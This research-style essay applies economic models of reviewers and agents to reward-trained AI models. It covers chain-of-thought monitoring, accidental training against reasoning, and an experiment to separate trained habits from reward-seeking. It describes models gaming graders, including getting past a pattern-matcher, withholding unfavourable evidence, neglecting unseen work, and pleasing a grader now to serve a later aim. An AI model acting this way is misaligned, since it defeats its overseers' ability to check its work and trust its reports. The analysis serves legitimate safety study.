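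In the economic models, the decision maker can defend itself by treating silence as bad news. That doesn't work well here because honest reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut either, so a reviewer who penalises silence also penalises honest work. Developers therefore try to keep rewards away from the reasoning altogether. Google avoids training directly against its monitors, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Developers still sometimes train against the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that one such accident affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and was at least the second at Anthropic.

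### Which predictions need foresight

The economic models describe people and institutions, so applying them to AI models is extrapolation. But many of their predictions follow from reinforcement alone, as the table shows.

| Prediction | Does reinforcement alone produce it? |
|---|---|
| The agent drops what the reviewer dislikes | Yes, if it sometimes produces an alternative |
| The agent works up to a strict threshold | Yes, if some of its attempts already pass |
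| The agent neglects work the reviewer can't see | Yes |
| The agent withholds unfavourable evidence | Yes, if silence earns more than disclosure |
| The agent responds to a threat that nobody has carried out | No |
| The agent adapts at once to a reviewer it has never met | No |
| The agent builds up trust over many reviews | Only if one reward covers the whole series |

Threats of rejection matter most in Turner's model. When the reviewer there makes the agent work harder, it never rejects anything, because the agent has already done enough to satisfy it. A reward-seeking model could likewise work harder without being rejected first, even when none of its usual work would meet a hostile grader's standard. This is the one clear way foresight might make an opposed reviewer more useful than it has been in the training experiments. But the same foresight would let the model look for an easier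 way past the grader, as DeepSeek did with the pattern-matcher.

Ahmadzadeh's visa officer also needs to look ahead, passing audits now to have more freedom later. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it doesn't directly reward a model for building a reputation. A model that satisfied its grader now to protect some later aim would behave like the officer, but Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish such a model from one that pursues only the reward.

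A trained habit can look like foresight. If a model's training included some tasks with working tests and others with broken ones, reinforcement could have taught it to be careful on the first kind and careless on the second. The notice about the dashboard's test would then have triggered that habit. Hacker Opus may likewise have learned to treat a visible grader as a cue. The experiments with planted documents are stronger evidence of foresight, because no earlier reward could have depended on facts the experimenters had just invented.

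The difference matters most once the reviewer is gone. Without its hostile reviewer, Turner's agent would go back to working less hard. A habit that training has reinforced doesn't depend on the reviewer's presence, so any improvement should last, at least on tasks like those in training, but a reward-seeker's improvement could disappear as soon as it believed that a more lenient grader had taken over. To test for this, a developer could train a model under a hostile grader, then teach one copy that the grader is still in charge and another that a lenient one has replaced it. The developer could then compare the quality of the two copies' work.
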